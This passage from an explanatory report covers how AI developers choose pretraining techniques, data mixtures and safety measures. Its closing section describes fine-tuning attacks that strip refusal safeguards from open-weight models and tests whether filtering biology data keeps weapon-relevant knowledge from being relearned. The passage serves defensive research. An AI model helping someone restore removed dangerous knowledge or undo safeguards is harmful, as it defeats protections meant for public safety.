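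A stabilizing technique can also benefit a run that was never going to fail, because a more stable model can be trained at a higher learning rate, which may help it learn faster. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) compared training with and without QK-norm in a model with 360 million parameters. The version without QK-norm did slightly better at the lowest learning rate, but QK-norm was useful at higher rates, where it prevented spikes. The Qwen team likewise found that its new architecture and Muon together allowed a higher learning rate and larger batches.

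Several teams also added protections only after something went wrong. Marin knew about QK-norm but chose not to use it until its run had problems, and InfiX-V1's team added clamps after it saw spikes. Not every large run needs the same protections. According to Marin, Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without QK-norm, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next needed neither QK-Clip nor clamping.

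The adoption dates do not show that stabilizing techniques spread faster than efficiency techniques. Researchers proposed a form of QK-norm in 2020, and a Google team used it in a 22-billion-parameter image model in 2023, but Marin still left it out in 2025. Muon, which developers adopted mainly for efficiency, went from a speed contest to a trillion-parameter run in about a year. SwiGLU clamping also spread quickly, from gpt-oss in 2025 to DeepSeek-V4 and InfiX-V1 in 2026. It takes only a few lines of code, and a team can add it during a run and see within days whether the spikes have stopped. Those advantages could explain its spread just as well as the protection it offers against a failed run.

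## How data recipes are chosen and changed

An optimizer or architecture is hard to replace partway through a production run, as Marin's repairs showed. The training text is easier to change because the same network can train on a different mixture from one day to the next. Developers therefore keep revising their data long after settling the rest of the recipe.

### What a data recipe contains

A data recipe covers the sources of the text, the filters that discard poor documents, the removal of duplicates (deduplication), the share of each kind of text in the mixture, the order of the text during training, and any synthetic text generated by other models.

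*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the recipe for a 501-billion-parameter model from the American developer Reflection. The team started with 245 billion web pages and removed exact copies, leaving 97 billion. It sorted these into mathematics, code, other technical subjects, general English and other languages, then removed near-duplicates and filtered each group separately. Widely used general filters would have discarded 80% to 88% of the technical web text in the final mixture.

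To compare filters, the team had a model score sample documents for quality from 0 to 4 and calculated each filter's efficiency:

e = (q_kept − q_all) / r

Here q_all is the average score before filtering, q_kept is the average afterward, and r is the fraction of tokens removed. A filter that removes 20% of the tokens and raises the average from 2.0 to 2.3 has an efficiency of 1.5. Discarding documents at random has an expected efficiency of zero.

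The final mixture used some text more than once and left some out:

| Kind of text | Unique tokens | Tokens used in training | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3.6 trillion | 8.4 trillion | 35% | 2.3 |
| English web | 5.5 trillion | 8.3 trillion | 35% | 1.5 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 2.7 trillion | 5.7 trillion | 24% | 2.1 |
| Web in other languages | 1.7 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 5% | 0.7 |
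| Other | 0.2 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 1% | 0.8 |

### DataDecide

The usual way to choose between two recipes is to train a small model on each and pick the recipe whose model scores higher. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this method works by also training larger models on every candidate recipe.

DataDecide compared 25 corpora, including well-known web collections such as C4 and FineWeb. Some were variants that left out code or Reddit, applied stricter filters, or blended two collections in different proportions. The team trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. That made 1,050 models, and the project used about 820,000 GPU-hours. Each full run used 100 tokens per parameter, though the second and third seeds of the smaller models stopped early.

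For every pair of corpora A and B, the correct choice is the one whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Decision accuracy is the fraction of pairs for which the small models pick the same winner:

accuracy = (1 / |P|) Σ 1[ sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B) ]

P is the set of pairs, ŷ is a corpus's score with the small model, y is its average score with the large ones, and the bracket counts 1 when the signs match and 0 otherwise. Take three corpora with invented scores:

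| Corpus | 150 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42.0 | 52.1 |
| B | 41.2 | 53.0 |
| C | 39.5 | 49.8 |

A scores 0.8 points higher than B with the small models, but B scores 0.9 points higher at the larger size, so the small models give the wrong ranking for that pair. They give the right ranking for both pairs that include C, so the decision accuracy is two out of three, or 67%. A developer that picked the corpus with the highest small-model score would train on A and score 0.9 points lower than with B.

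In the real experiment, comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two corpora about 80% of the time, using about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong, compared with the 150 expected from random guessing. Many of the errors were probably between corpora of nearly equal quality, where a wrong choice makes little difference. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of scores across seeds was as high as 2 points on most tasks for some corpora.

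The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes. These fits can in principle predict when one corpus will overtake another, which a test at a single size cannot do, but none led to better decisions than single-size tests that used the same compute.

The choice of measure mattered more. A multiple-choice benchmark normally gives credit only if the model rates the right answer as the most probable. Suppose one small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and another gives it 0.28, but both give a wrong answer 0.30. Both score zero on that question, although the second is closer to getting it right. When Magnusson and colleagues used the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, rose from near chance to about 80%. With such measures, HumanEval, MBPP and three of the multiple-choice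 benchmarks became more than 80% predictable with only 0.01% of the larger model's compute, roughly enough to train the 10-million-parameter model. Two mathematics benchmarks stayed close to chance. As the test models approached the target size, ordinary accuracy became the better predictor.

Reflection, which tests data changes on the same scaling ladder as architecture changes, had less success with small models. It found little signal in those with fewer than 500 million active parameters, possibly because it was looking for smaller effects. Reflection tries to detect changes of just over 5% in compute efficiency, while many of the corpora in *DataDecide* differ in their entire source or filtering method.

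### Searching for a mixture

A developer with 24 kinds of text can combine them in endless proportions, so it cannot simply test every candidate. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method behind Olmo 3. They train many very small models on random mixtures and, for each benchmark task, fit a formula that predicts the error from the mixture:

f(p) = c + exp(a · p)

Here p lists the share of each kind of text, and the fit determines c and the list of numbers a. Software then searches for the mixture with the lowest average predicted error, subject to a limit on repetition:

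pⱼ ≤ kNⱼ / R

Nⱼ is the number of available tokens of kind j, R is the length of the production run in tokens, and k is the maximum number of passes. With 100 billion tokens of one kind, a run of 6 trillion tokens and a limit of four passes, that kind can make up at most 6.7% of the mixture.

The team recommends training at least 3(m + 1) small models for m kinds of text, or at least 75 for 24 kinds. Training 75 models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each takes about 7% as much compute as training one model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Mixtures ranked in a similar order at these two model sizes, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). With 1-million-parameter models, the correlation was only 0.73.

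The mixture with the lowest predicted error was not the best one at 1 billion parameters. The team got better results by penalizing mixtures that differed greatly from the natural proportions of the text. The penalty probably keeps the search from choosing mixtures that look good only because of errors in the formula.

New data sources arrive throughout development. To avoid repeating the full search each time, the team froze the proportions among unchanged sources and recalculated only the rest. Over five updates, this kept 95% of the benefit of a full search with 74% fewer runs.

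### Do the rankings hold at larger sizes and in longer runs?

Data teams often train all their small models with the same hyperparameters to compare recipes fairly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that another team usually tunes the hyperparameters for the chosen data afterward. When they compared DCLM, a popular web corpus, with a more strictly deduplicated version, DCLM was better at one learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one.

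A single training step helps to explain this. With learning rate η, it changes the loss on the test text by roughly

Δ ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

where a measures how well the training text's gradient matches the test text's, and b measures the effect of curvature. Suppose corpus A has a = 1.0 and b = 8, and corpus B has a = 0.9 and b = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0089. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.08, so the ranking reverses.

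The team addresses this by training the small models at a very low learning rate, where the first term dominates. Across 23 recipes, the rankings from a 125-million-parameter model then correlated above 0.95 with those from a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model. But a model trained this way learns little, so the method is probably better for comparing losses than for testing harder abilities.

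Studies disagree about whether the best data mixture changes with model size. *Domain2Vec* (2025) blended two corpora in several proportions and found that the ranking of the blends barely changed between 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, as long as the test text stayed the same. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models did best with more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. Both findings could be right, because even if the ranking stays the same for each test, the sizes of the gains can change, and so can the best compromise between tests. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mid-training mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a manually tuned one at 16 billion parameters, but that is only twice the size.

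Longer training creates another problem, because the best text runs out. If Reflection ran a test with 1% of Beam's training tokens, the model would train on 84 billion tokens of code. The company has 3.6 trillion, so the test would never repeat a token, whereas the production run uses each code token 2.3 times on average. A recipe that relies on a small amount of excellent text would therefore look better in the test than it would in production. To prevent this, Reflection reduces the available text in proportion to the length of the run. Here, it would make only 36 billion tokens of code available, so that the small model also trains on each one about 2.3 times.

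These studies support using small models to reject clearly worse data. They offer weaker support for making fine adjustments to a run of 20 trillion tokens, because most of the controlled comparisons used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

### Tests from a saved checkpoint

Developers can also test data on a model that is already partly trained. To assess a new dataset for Olmo 3's mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues usually took a saved checkpoint and trained it on 5 billion tokens of the new text mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, while lowering the learning rate. They compared the result with the same checkpoint trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they evaluated 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five.

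The web-only comparison matters because lowering the learning rate can itself improve a model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that a 72-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1 during a final stage of only 14 billion tokens. Without a second run on ordinary text, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the data.

These tests also show where a dataset makes a model worse. Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions raised Olmo 3's MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered its GSM8K mathematics score from 22.4 to 21.2. Another short test revealed a formatting mistake. When the team included the special markers that separate turns in a chat, the model began producing them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring software could no longer read the answers.

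A short test may not predict the effect of a longer stage. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) therefore repeats its tests at six lengths, from 2.1 billion to 75 billion tokens. The Olmo team combined promising datasets in full 100-billion-token trials, then fine-tuned the resulting models to check that the gains lasted. Over five rounds, the average score in mathematics rose from 47.4 to 57.1. Two deliberately lopsided mixtures showed the trade-offs:

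| Mid-training mixture | Science questions | Open-ended questions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly web text and questions | 66.3 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Mostly mathematics, code and reasoning | 62.5 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mixture | 66.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

A developer can sometimes avoid choosing between data mixtures by training a version of the model on each and averaging their weights. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with three versions trained from the same starting point on slightly different mid-training mixtures. The averaged model beat all three. A developer can't combine two different architectures this way, because their weights don't correspond.

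### Contamination, repetition and synthetic text

These tests make it easy to keep whatever data raises benchmark scores, but a team that does so will tend to select text that contains the benchmarks. The Olmo team found complete test sets inside popular public datasets, sometimes with every question pasted into a template, and its first detection tool missed some of them. Removing the copies substantially lowered the scores on several benchmarks, including DROP, a reading test, though part of the decline may reflect the loss of legitimate practice examples. The GSM8K score rose, perhaps because the leaked questions had a different format from the test.

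Text can also be too close to a benchmark without copying it. For Olmo 3, the team generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark. After mid-training on this text, the model scored 13.2 points higher on MATH and 13.9 points higher on GSM8K than its starting checkpoint. The GSM8K gain suggests that the model learned more than the style of one test, but both gains include the effect of further training.

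Moderate repetition of training data seems fairly safe. *Olmix* cites earlier research that found almost no harm from up to four passes over the same text. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) used four passes over 570 billion high-quality tokens because its team had previously found that this could work better than one pass over a larger, lower-quality corpus. Olmo 3 repeated the best 5% of some web text up to seven times. However, small tests without Reflection's correction don't measure the effects of repetition, so a developer may discover the harm only late in the production run.

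Synthetic text is now a large part of many recipes, and made up about 58% of Olmo 3's mid-training mixture. It can provide worked solutions and explanations that are scarce on the web. But model-written text tends to repeat what is typical and leave out what is rare. Suppose a subject appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and each generation of models mentions it half as often as its training text did. After three generations, it appears in one of every 80,000. Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. *DeepSeek-V4* cites it as a reason for filtering out mass-produced and templated web pages.

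Sebastian Borgeaud, who led pretraining for Google's Gemini 3, discussed synthetic data on The MAD Podcast in a chapter titled "Synthetic data: powerful, dangerous". According to gdymind's notes from a question session with the Gemini team, output from weaker models ends up on the web and can harm a stronger model that trains on it, and watermarks can identify only some of this output. The notes are one attendee's summary, so they may not reflect the team's exact views.

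Short tests can detect some of the harm from synthetic text. The Olmo team tried five synthetic datasets from Nvidia's Nemotron collection and rejected four because they did worse than natural text. A gradual loss of variety would be harder to detect, since a short test measures a few common skills and the weakness may appear only when users ask about something unusual. Public evidence of such delayed harm in production models is limited, but developers have little reason to publish it.

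### Data compared with optimizers

Testing a data change usually takes less compute than testing an optimizer. A 10-billion-token test on the full 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would take about 0.2% of its pretraining compute. Moonshot's AdamW comparison run took about 0.5% of Kimi K2's pretraining compute, even though it used a much smaller model. However, preparing the data can take a lot of work. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute collected 238 million PDF documents and kept 108 million after extracting and filtering the text.

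A data change is also easier to reverse. If new text does harm, the developer can return to a checkpoint and continue with the old mixture, without changing the optimizer or network. Correcting a mistake made late in training takes little compute. But if the developer notices a flaw in the early data only after trillions of tokens, going back means repeating most of the run. Continuing instead may not remove everything the model learned from that data, which is also a concern for developers who filter text for safety.

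Rivals can copy an optimizer from a page of equations, but a table of mixing weights is of little use without the text. When a developer releases the text, copying is easy. Instella-MoE's mid-training, for example, used the Allen Institute's published mixture with only small changes. When the license is restrictive, a rival can try to recreate the data. The Allen Institute did this with two datasets, SwallowMath and SwallowCode, by following their published methods but using a different model to rewrite the text. The mathematics copy did at least as well as the original, raising the MATH score by 18.5 points compared with 16.0 for the original. The code copy did worse, raising the HumanEval score by 5.0 points compared with 10.3. A developer that keeps both its text and its methods secret can therefore probably keep a data advantage longer than an optimizer advantage.

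## Who decides, and how techniques spread between developers

After techniques pass their tests, someone still has to choose which ones to use in a production run, check that they work together, and turn down the rest.

### From a proposal to a production run

At Google, new techniques start with individual researchers. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an edited transcript from 2026, Jeff Dean says that many people run small experiments and present the results. If a result looks promising, the group may suggest combining it with something else. Dean says they should base decisions on data partly because everyone shares the same pool of research compute. His colleague Noam Shazeer adds that real-world results are a great way to get people to agree.

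Choosing techniques still takes a lot of judgment, even with data. Sholto Douglas, who worked at Google DeepMind before moving to Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024 that researchers have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is cutting them down. Some changes help small models but hurt large ones, so someone has to guess from trend lines and intuition which gains will hold at larger scale.

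Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that a small group makes the final decisions on architecture and data, and that other teams' improvements have to pass through it. His account draws partly on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier developers. A developer can easily hire more people to collect data or build evaluations, but Lambert thinks enlarging the deciding group "seems impossible". That is plausible, because the choices depend on each other. For example, Kimi K2's compressed attention ruled out QK-norm as a fix for the exploding attention scores that came with the Muon optimizer, so whoever chose the optimizer had to know about the attention design.

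Lambert wants information to flow upward from the people who train the models. He warns against leaders who impose technical choices that experiments don't support, and against teams that force their work into the model to get credit. But a lack of leadership can also do damage, as SemiAnalysis believes it did to Behemoth.

A de-risking run tests the production recipe only if the leads allow no major changes afterward, so they need to freeze the recipe well before the main run starts. Developers don't publish these freeze dates, but GPT-4.5's large de-risking run reportedly took place six to nine months before its main run, which suggests how early a team may have to make its biggest choices.

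### Why techniques queue for pretraining

Developers do only a few large pretraining runs a year, as Lambert notes, so each improvement has to wait for the next one. Suppose a developer freezes a new recipe every six months. A technique that finishes testing at a random time waits three months on average, and one that misses the freeze by a week waits nearly six months. The wait leaves time for more tests, but it also tempts researchers to push a half-tested technique into the current run. Other candidates accumulate during the wait, so the next run has to take several at once.

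Post-training can absorb improvements almost continuously. Lambert's example is Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's post-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Between mid-July and November 21, 2024, the team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, or nearly eight a day. Some were intermediate versions or other developers' models, but hundreds came from the team's own experiments:

| Model size | Share of experiments | GPUs per run | Time per run |
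|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 80% or more | 8 or 32 | Less than a day |
| 70 billion | About 19% | 32 or 64 | Two to three days |
| 405 billion | A handful | 256 | Several days |

The Tülu team could train the largest model, see what went wrong, and train it again, which would be too expensive for any pretraining team. Results also transferred very well from small models to large ones, but switching to a different base model was harder.

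These figures are for fine-tuning in 2024. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models takes far more computation, because the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them. As those runs grow, post-training teams will probably have to ration their largest tests too.

### Gemini 3's budget for complexity and risk

Sebastian Borgeaud's December 2025 interview about Gemini 3 on The MAD Podcast gives the most specific account of how a closed developer chooses training techniques. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, a third-party summary, quotes Borgeaud as saying that perhaps 150 to 200 people worked day to day on pretraining, including data, the model, infrastructure and evaluations. The team has "a certain budget of complexity" and can take on only so much research risk "before things go bad", so it often chooses a slightly simpler and slightly worse version of an idea over the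 best-performing one.

This is partly because a complicated technique makes other people's work harder. One chapter of the podcast is about researchers who either integrate their work or slow everyone down. If a technique takes an hour a week from each of 200 colleagues, it uses up the time of five full-time employees.

A simpler version may also be less likely to fail. Take the earlier example of a $500 million run in which a failure costs $450 million, and suppose the best version of a technique saves 5% of the run but has a 3% chance of failing. Its expected gain is

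0.97 × $25 million − 0.03 × $450 million ≈ $11 million

A simpler version that saves only 4% but has a 1% chance of failing is worth about $15 million. The developer should choose it, even though it would look worse in every small test.

### How small risks add up

A team that accepts only low-risk changes can still end up with a high-risk run. If each of n changes has a probability p of causing serious trouble, and the risks are independent, the chance of trouble somewhere is

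P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten changes each carry an independent 3% risk of causing a problem, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Developers still bundle changes because the gains also add up.

The techniques probably don't fail independently. Several may share a weakness, such as sensitivity to outliers, and tend to fail together. In the extreme case, all ten would fail in the same 3% of runs, so the risk for the bundle would also be 3%.

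Interactions raise the risk instead. Two changes that are each safe alone may fail in combination, and ten changes form 45 pairs. If every pair has a 0.5% chance of a harmful interaction, the total risk is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ × 0.995⁴⁵ ≈ 41%

Five changes form only ten pairs, and the risk of a harmful interaction is about 18%. Halving the bundle therefore removes more than half of the risk, which is a good reason to limit the size of the bundle as well as test each change. Testing the combination on a large model will catch some harmful interactions, but not those that appear only at full size or late in training.

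The 3% is also a guess. To measure a failure rate that low, a developer would need dozens of full-scale runs with the same technique, and no developer has that many. The budget Borgeaud describes probably comes from experienced judgment rather than calculation.

### Dividing computation between experiments and big runs

Testing more would reduce these risks, but it uses chips that could train the next model. Every pretraining team has to decide how much compute goes to research and how much to "scaling the last best thing that you landed on", as Douglas put it on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He guessed that ten times as much compute would make the Gemini program about five times faster. If speed grows as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.7, doubling the compute would make the program about 1.6 times faster.

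The host asked why, in that case, developers don't spend a larger share on experiments. Douglas answered that big runs provide information a team can't get any other way. A team that did only small-scale research might keep improving efficiency at that scale while moving toward methods that fail on large models.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split for three companies. The figures for the two Chinese ones, MiniMax and Z.ai, rest on documents from their stock-market listings:

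| Company | Period | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are rough. For GPT-4.5, the largest item in OpenAI's total, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Values in the middle of those ranges give about $390 million, but the lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion. The remaining spending covered synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released, as well as testing techniques.

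Even a developer that spends most of its research compute on experiments can afford few large ones. Suppose it sets aside $1 billion a year to test pretraining techniques for a $500 million run. That would buy 2,000 tests at a thousandth of the size of the run, or 20 at a tenth. Those 20 large tests have to cover every promising optimizer, architecture and data recipe, and their combinations, so a technique may have to wait for its final test and then wait again to be included in the run.

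### YOLO runs

A developer can skip much of this queue with a YOLO run ("you only live once"), which changes many things at once without testing each one properly. Such a run relies on the judgment of the people in charge, and Lambert writes in Interconnects that managing one well is a coveted skill. He adds that choices made without experimental support sometimes succeed, because so many techniques still work, but that they set a bad precedent.

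A developer that is behind its rivals has more reason to gamble on a risky training recipe than the market leader does. Suppose the risky recipe has a 40% chance of producing a leading model and otherwise produces nothing of value. For the developer that is behind, a leading model would be worth $1 billion, while its safe recipe would produce a mediocre model worth $100 million. The gamble is worth $400 million on average, four times as much as the safe choice. The market leader's safe recipe already produces a model worth $1 billion. Even if the risky recipe could raise that to $1.5 billion, the gamble would be worth only $600 million on average, so the leader should refuse it.

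A YOLO run also saves the developer that is behind the months it would have spent on tests. But the developer may have money for only one run, and if that run fails, it learns little, because nobody can tell which of the many changes was responsible. It might do better to copy techniques that have already worked in other developers' large models, or to try all the changes together on a medium-sized model first.

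As SemiAnalysis describes it, Meta's Behemoth resembled a YOLO run, with several major changes and too few ablations. It is unknown whether Meta saw this as a deliberate gamble.

### How techniques spread

Copying can save a developer much of the cost of experiments. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier should therefore be able to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't. Excluding MiniMax's video models from the final runs lowers its share to about 12%, though that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on those models. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

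Techniques spread partly through papers, which explain how a method works and usually report where it helped. But most published changes to the transformer helped other teams little or not at all, so developers normally test a published technique before adopting it. A paper about a successful large model is much better evidence for the techniques used in it. Moonshot's publications on Muon, for example, described the problems that appeared as models grew and how to fix them.

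Releasing a model's weights also reveals its architecture, because nobody can run a model without knowing how its parts connect. That allowed Moonshot to start Kimi K2 from DeepSeek-V3's design. Other developers still can't learn the learning rates, the training data or the failed ideas from the weights.

Shared libraries make a technique easy to try, as PyTorch did with Muon. They can also spread faults, such as the torch.sum bug that crashed GPT-4.5's training.

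Researchers who change employers carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed and how much tuning a successful one needed. Confidentiality agreements may stop them from taking code or documents, but they can hardly forget what didn't work. Douglas, for example, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, though there is no public record of any technique that moved with him. Such moves may matter more than papers for closed developers, but their effect is the hardest to measure.

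Denain and Wu write that techniques also spread through rumors and the study of rivals' models. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough, because a developer can then focus its experiments on it. Developers can also train on a rival's outputs. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Training on such text can transfer abilities, but the text reveals little about the optimizer or architecture of the model that produced it.

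### What open and closed developers disclose

Developers fall roughly into three groups:

| Kind of developer | Examples | What they usually publish | What they usually withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | K2 Team, Allen Institute, Marin | Weights, data, code and training logs | Some failed experiments |
| Open weights | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Weights, architecture, optimizer and selected tests | Training text, exact data mixture and most rejected ideas |
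| Closed | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Test results, safety reports and interviews | Model size, architecture, data and test runs |

The groups overlap, since OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models. MiniMax explained unusually frankly why it had dropped a technique and returned to full attention for M2.

An interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk shows how a closed developer can discuss a technique without revealing its details. The interviewer asked whether Google had changed its method of distillation. When Oriol Vinyals began to answer, Dean jokingly interrupted with "Don't tell!", and Vinyals's answer stayed general. He said that one excellent teacher model now replaces the 50 used in the early research, and that the recipe otherwise follows the original paper with "modest tweaks". Rivals can learn from this that the simple method works at Google's scale, but they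 would have to find the tweaks themselves.

When developers keep failed tests secret, they end up repeating each other's failures. If five closed developers each spend $50 million on a large test of the same bad idea, the last four tests cost $200 million and add little to what everyone could have learned from the first. But the developer that ran the first test has an advantage if it keeps quiet, because its rivals then spend time and money on the same idea.

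### AI agents that run training experiments

AI agents now do much of the routine experimental work. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its coding agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research operation (Mink, *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*). In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's researchers also had more compute by then, so the agents may not be the only cause of the increase.

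Agents are better at some parts of this work than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, OpenAI's agents could finish without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). Checking runs is a large part of the job that Borgeaud hoped agents would take over.

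Researchers have also built systems in which an agent handles the whole experimental loop. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that edits the code for training a small language model on a single GPU, runs it, and learns from the resulting loss. The agent beat human experts on this benchmark. Stopping unpromising experiments early made it up to 2.4 times more efficient, though this could also reject an optimizer that outperforms others only late in training. *Athanor* (2026) applies a similar approach to post-training. The agent chooses the data and writes the training programs, while separate software runs and measures the experiments, so the agent can keep several going at once.

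Inventing a technique seems to be harder for AI agents. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This was only one technique, so agents might do better on others. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* also calls agents' early results on the NanoGPT speedrun underwhelming for their cost, but notes that the newest models could change this.

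*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, based on evidence from inside Anthropic. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Much of the supporting evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't check how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

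Cotra uses a simple model in which the rate of finding compute multipliers depends equally on research labor L and experiment compute K:

rate ∝ √(L × K)

If agents increase effective labor tenfold and compute stays the same, the rate rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Agents can therefore speed up research substantially even when chips are scarce. But the formula treats all experiment compute alike, and a thousand small tests cannot replace a large one for checking whether a gain survives at scale.

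Agents might even lengthen the queue for large tests. Suppose a developer tries 100 ideas a month on small models, five pass, and it has enough compute to test two of those on a large model. If agents raise the number of ideas to 500 and the same share pass, the developer has 25 candidates but can still test only two. It can choose better candidates, but the share it can test at scale falls from 40% to 8%.

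Agents could ease the shortage by making small tests more reliable. They could tune the baseline as carefully as the new technique, repeat promising results with more seeds, and look for bugs before anyone schedules a large test. Each of these checks would remove false gains that now waste large tests, but they would help less with techniques that work on small models and fail only on large ones.

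According to OpenAI, people still judge which results to pursue and make the final decision on "whether to scale, pause, or deploy" systems (Fortune, 2026). Dean expects agents to produce significant components of Google's models by 2027, under researchers' guidance. If that happens, the small group that approves changes will have far more candidates to judge but still only a few production runs a year in which to use them.

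## Safety-motivated changes to pretraining

The people who approve changes to a pretraining run also judge proposals meant to make the model safer. These proposals rarely raise benchmark scores, so their cost matters as much as their effect. A pretraining team would also ask how large a model the researchers tested, whether a developer can undo the change, and whether the benefit remains after post-training.

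Most proposals change the training text, either to remove dangerous knowledge or to alter the material about AI systems. A few would store dangerous knowledge in separate weights that the developer can later delete.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge in post-training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. This protects open-weight models poorly, because anyone who downloads the weights can usually undo the safeguard with a few hundred steps of further training. Knowledge that the model never learned in pretraining should be harder to bring out.

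*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology that might help someone make a weapon. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Training each model takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 1% of the compute used to pretrain the K2 flagship.

Their filter had two stages. Software first checked each document against a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier then estimated how likely each of the others was to be dangerous. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged, 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the mid-training documents. The team repeated some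 of the remaining text to keep the run the same length.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio, the usual multiple-choice test for this kind of knowledge, by always picking the longest answer. The team therefore kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone. It also used a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

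The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology for 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Each attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so a determined attacker could easily run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find good text harder to get than compute, and note that WMDP's data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

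Further training on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either. By contrast, training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. However, the team did not apply instruction tuning or reinforcement learning to its filtered models, so the experiment covers only part of a production model's training.

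### What a filter costs, and what it misses

The classifier used about 0.8% as much computation as training the model, but its share of machine time was larger. Filtering occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar training run at about 20,000 GPU-hours, so filtering would take about 14% as many GPU-hours as training. Small classifiers probably leave much of a GPU idle, so better engineering could reduce the GPU-hours needed for filtering.

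The classifier's share of compute also falls as models grow, because filtering takes a fixed amount of compute per token, while training takes an amount proportional to the number of active parameters. For a model with the K2 flagship's 23.6 billion active parameters, the share would fall from 0.8% to about 0.25%.

Losing text also does little harm if the losses are spread evenly. Reflection used Beam's science and mathematics text 2.1 times on average. If a filter removed 8.4% of it, the average would rise to 2.3, well below the four passes that earlier research found nearly harmless. But a biology filter would remove a much larger share of the text in some subjects.

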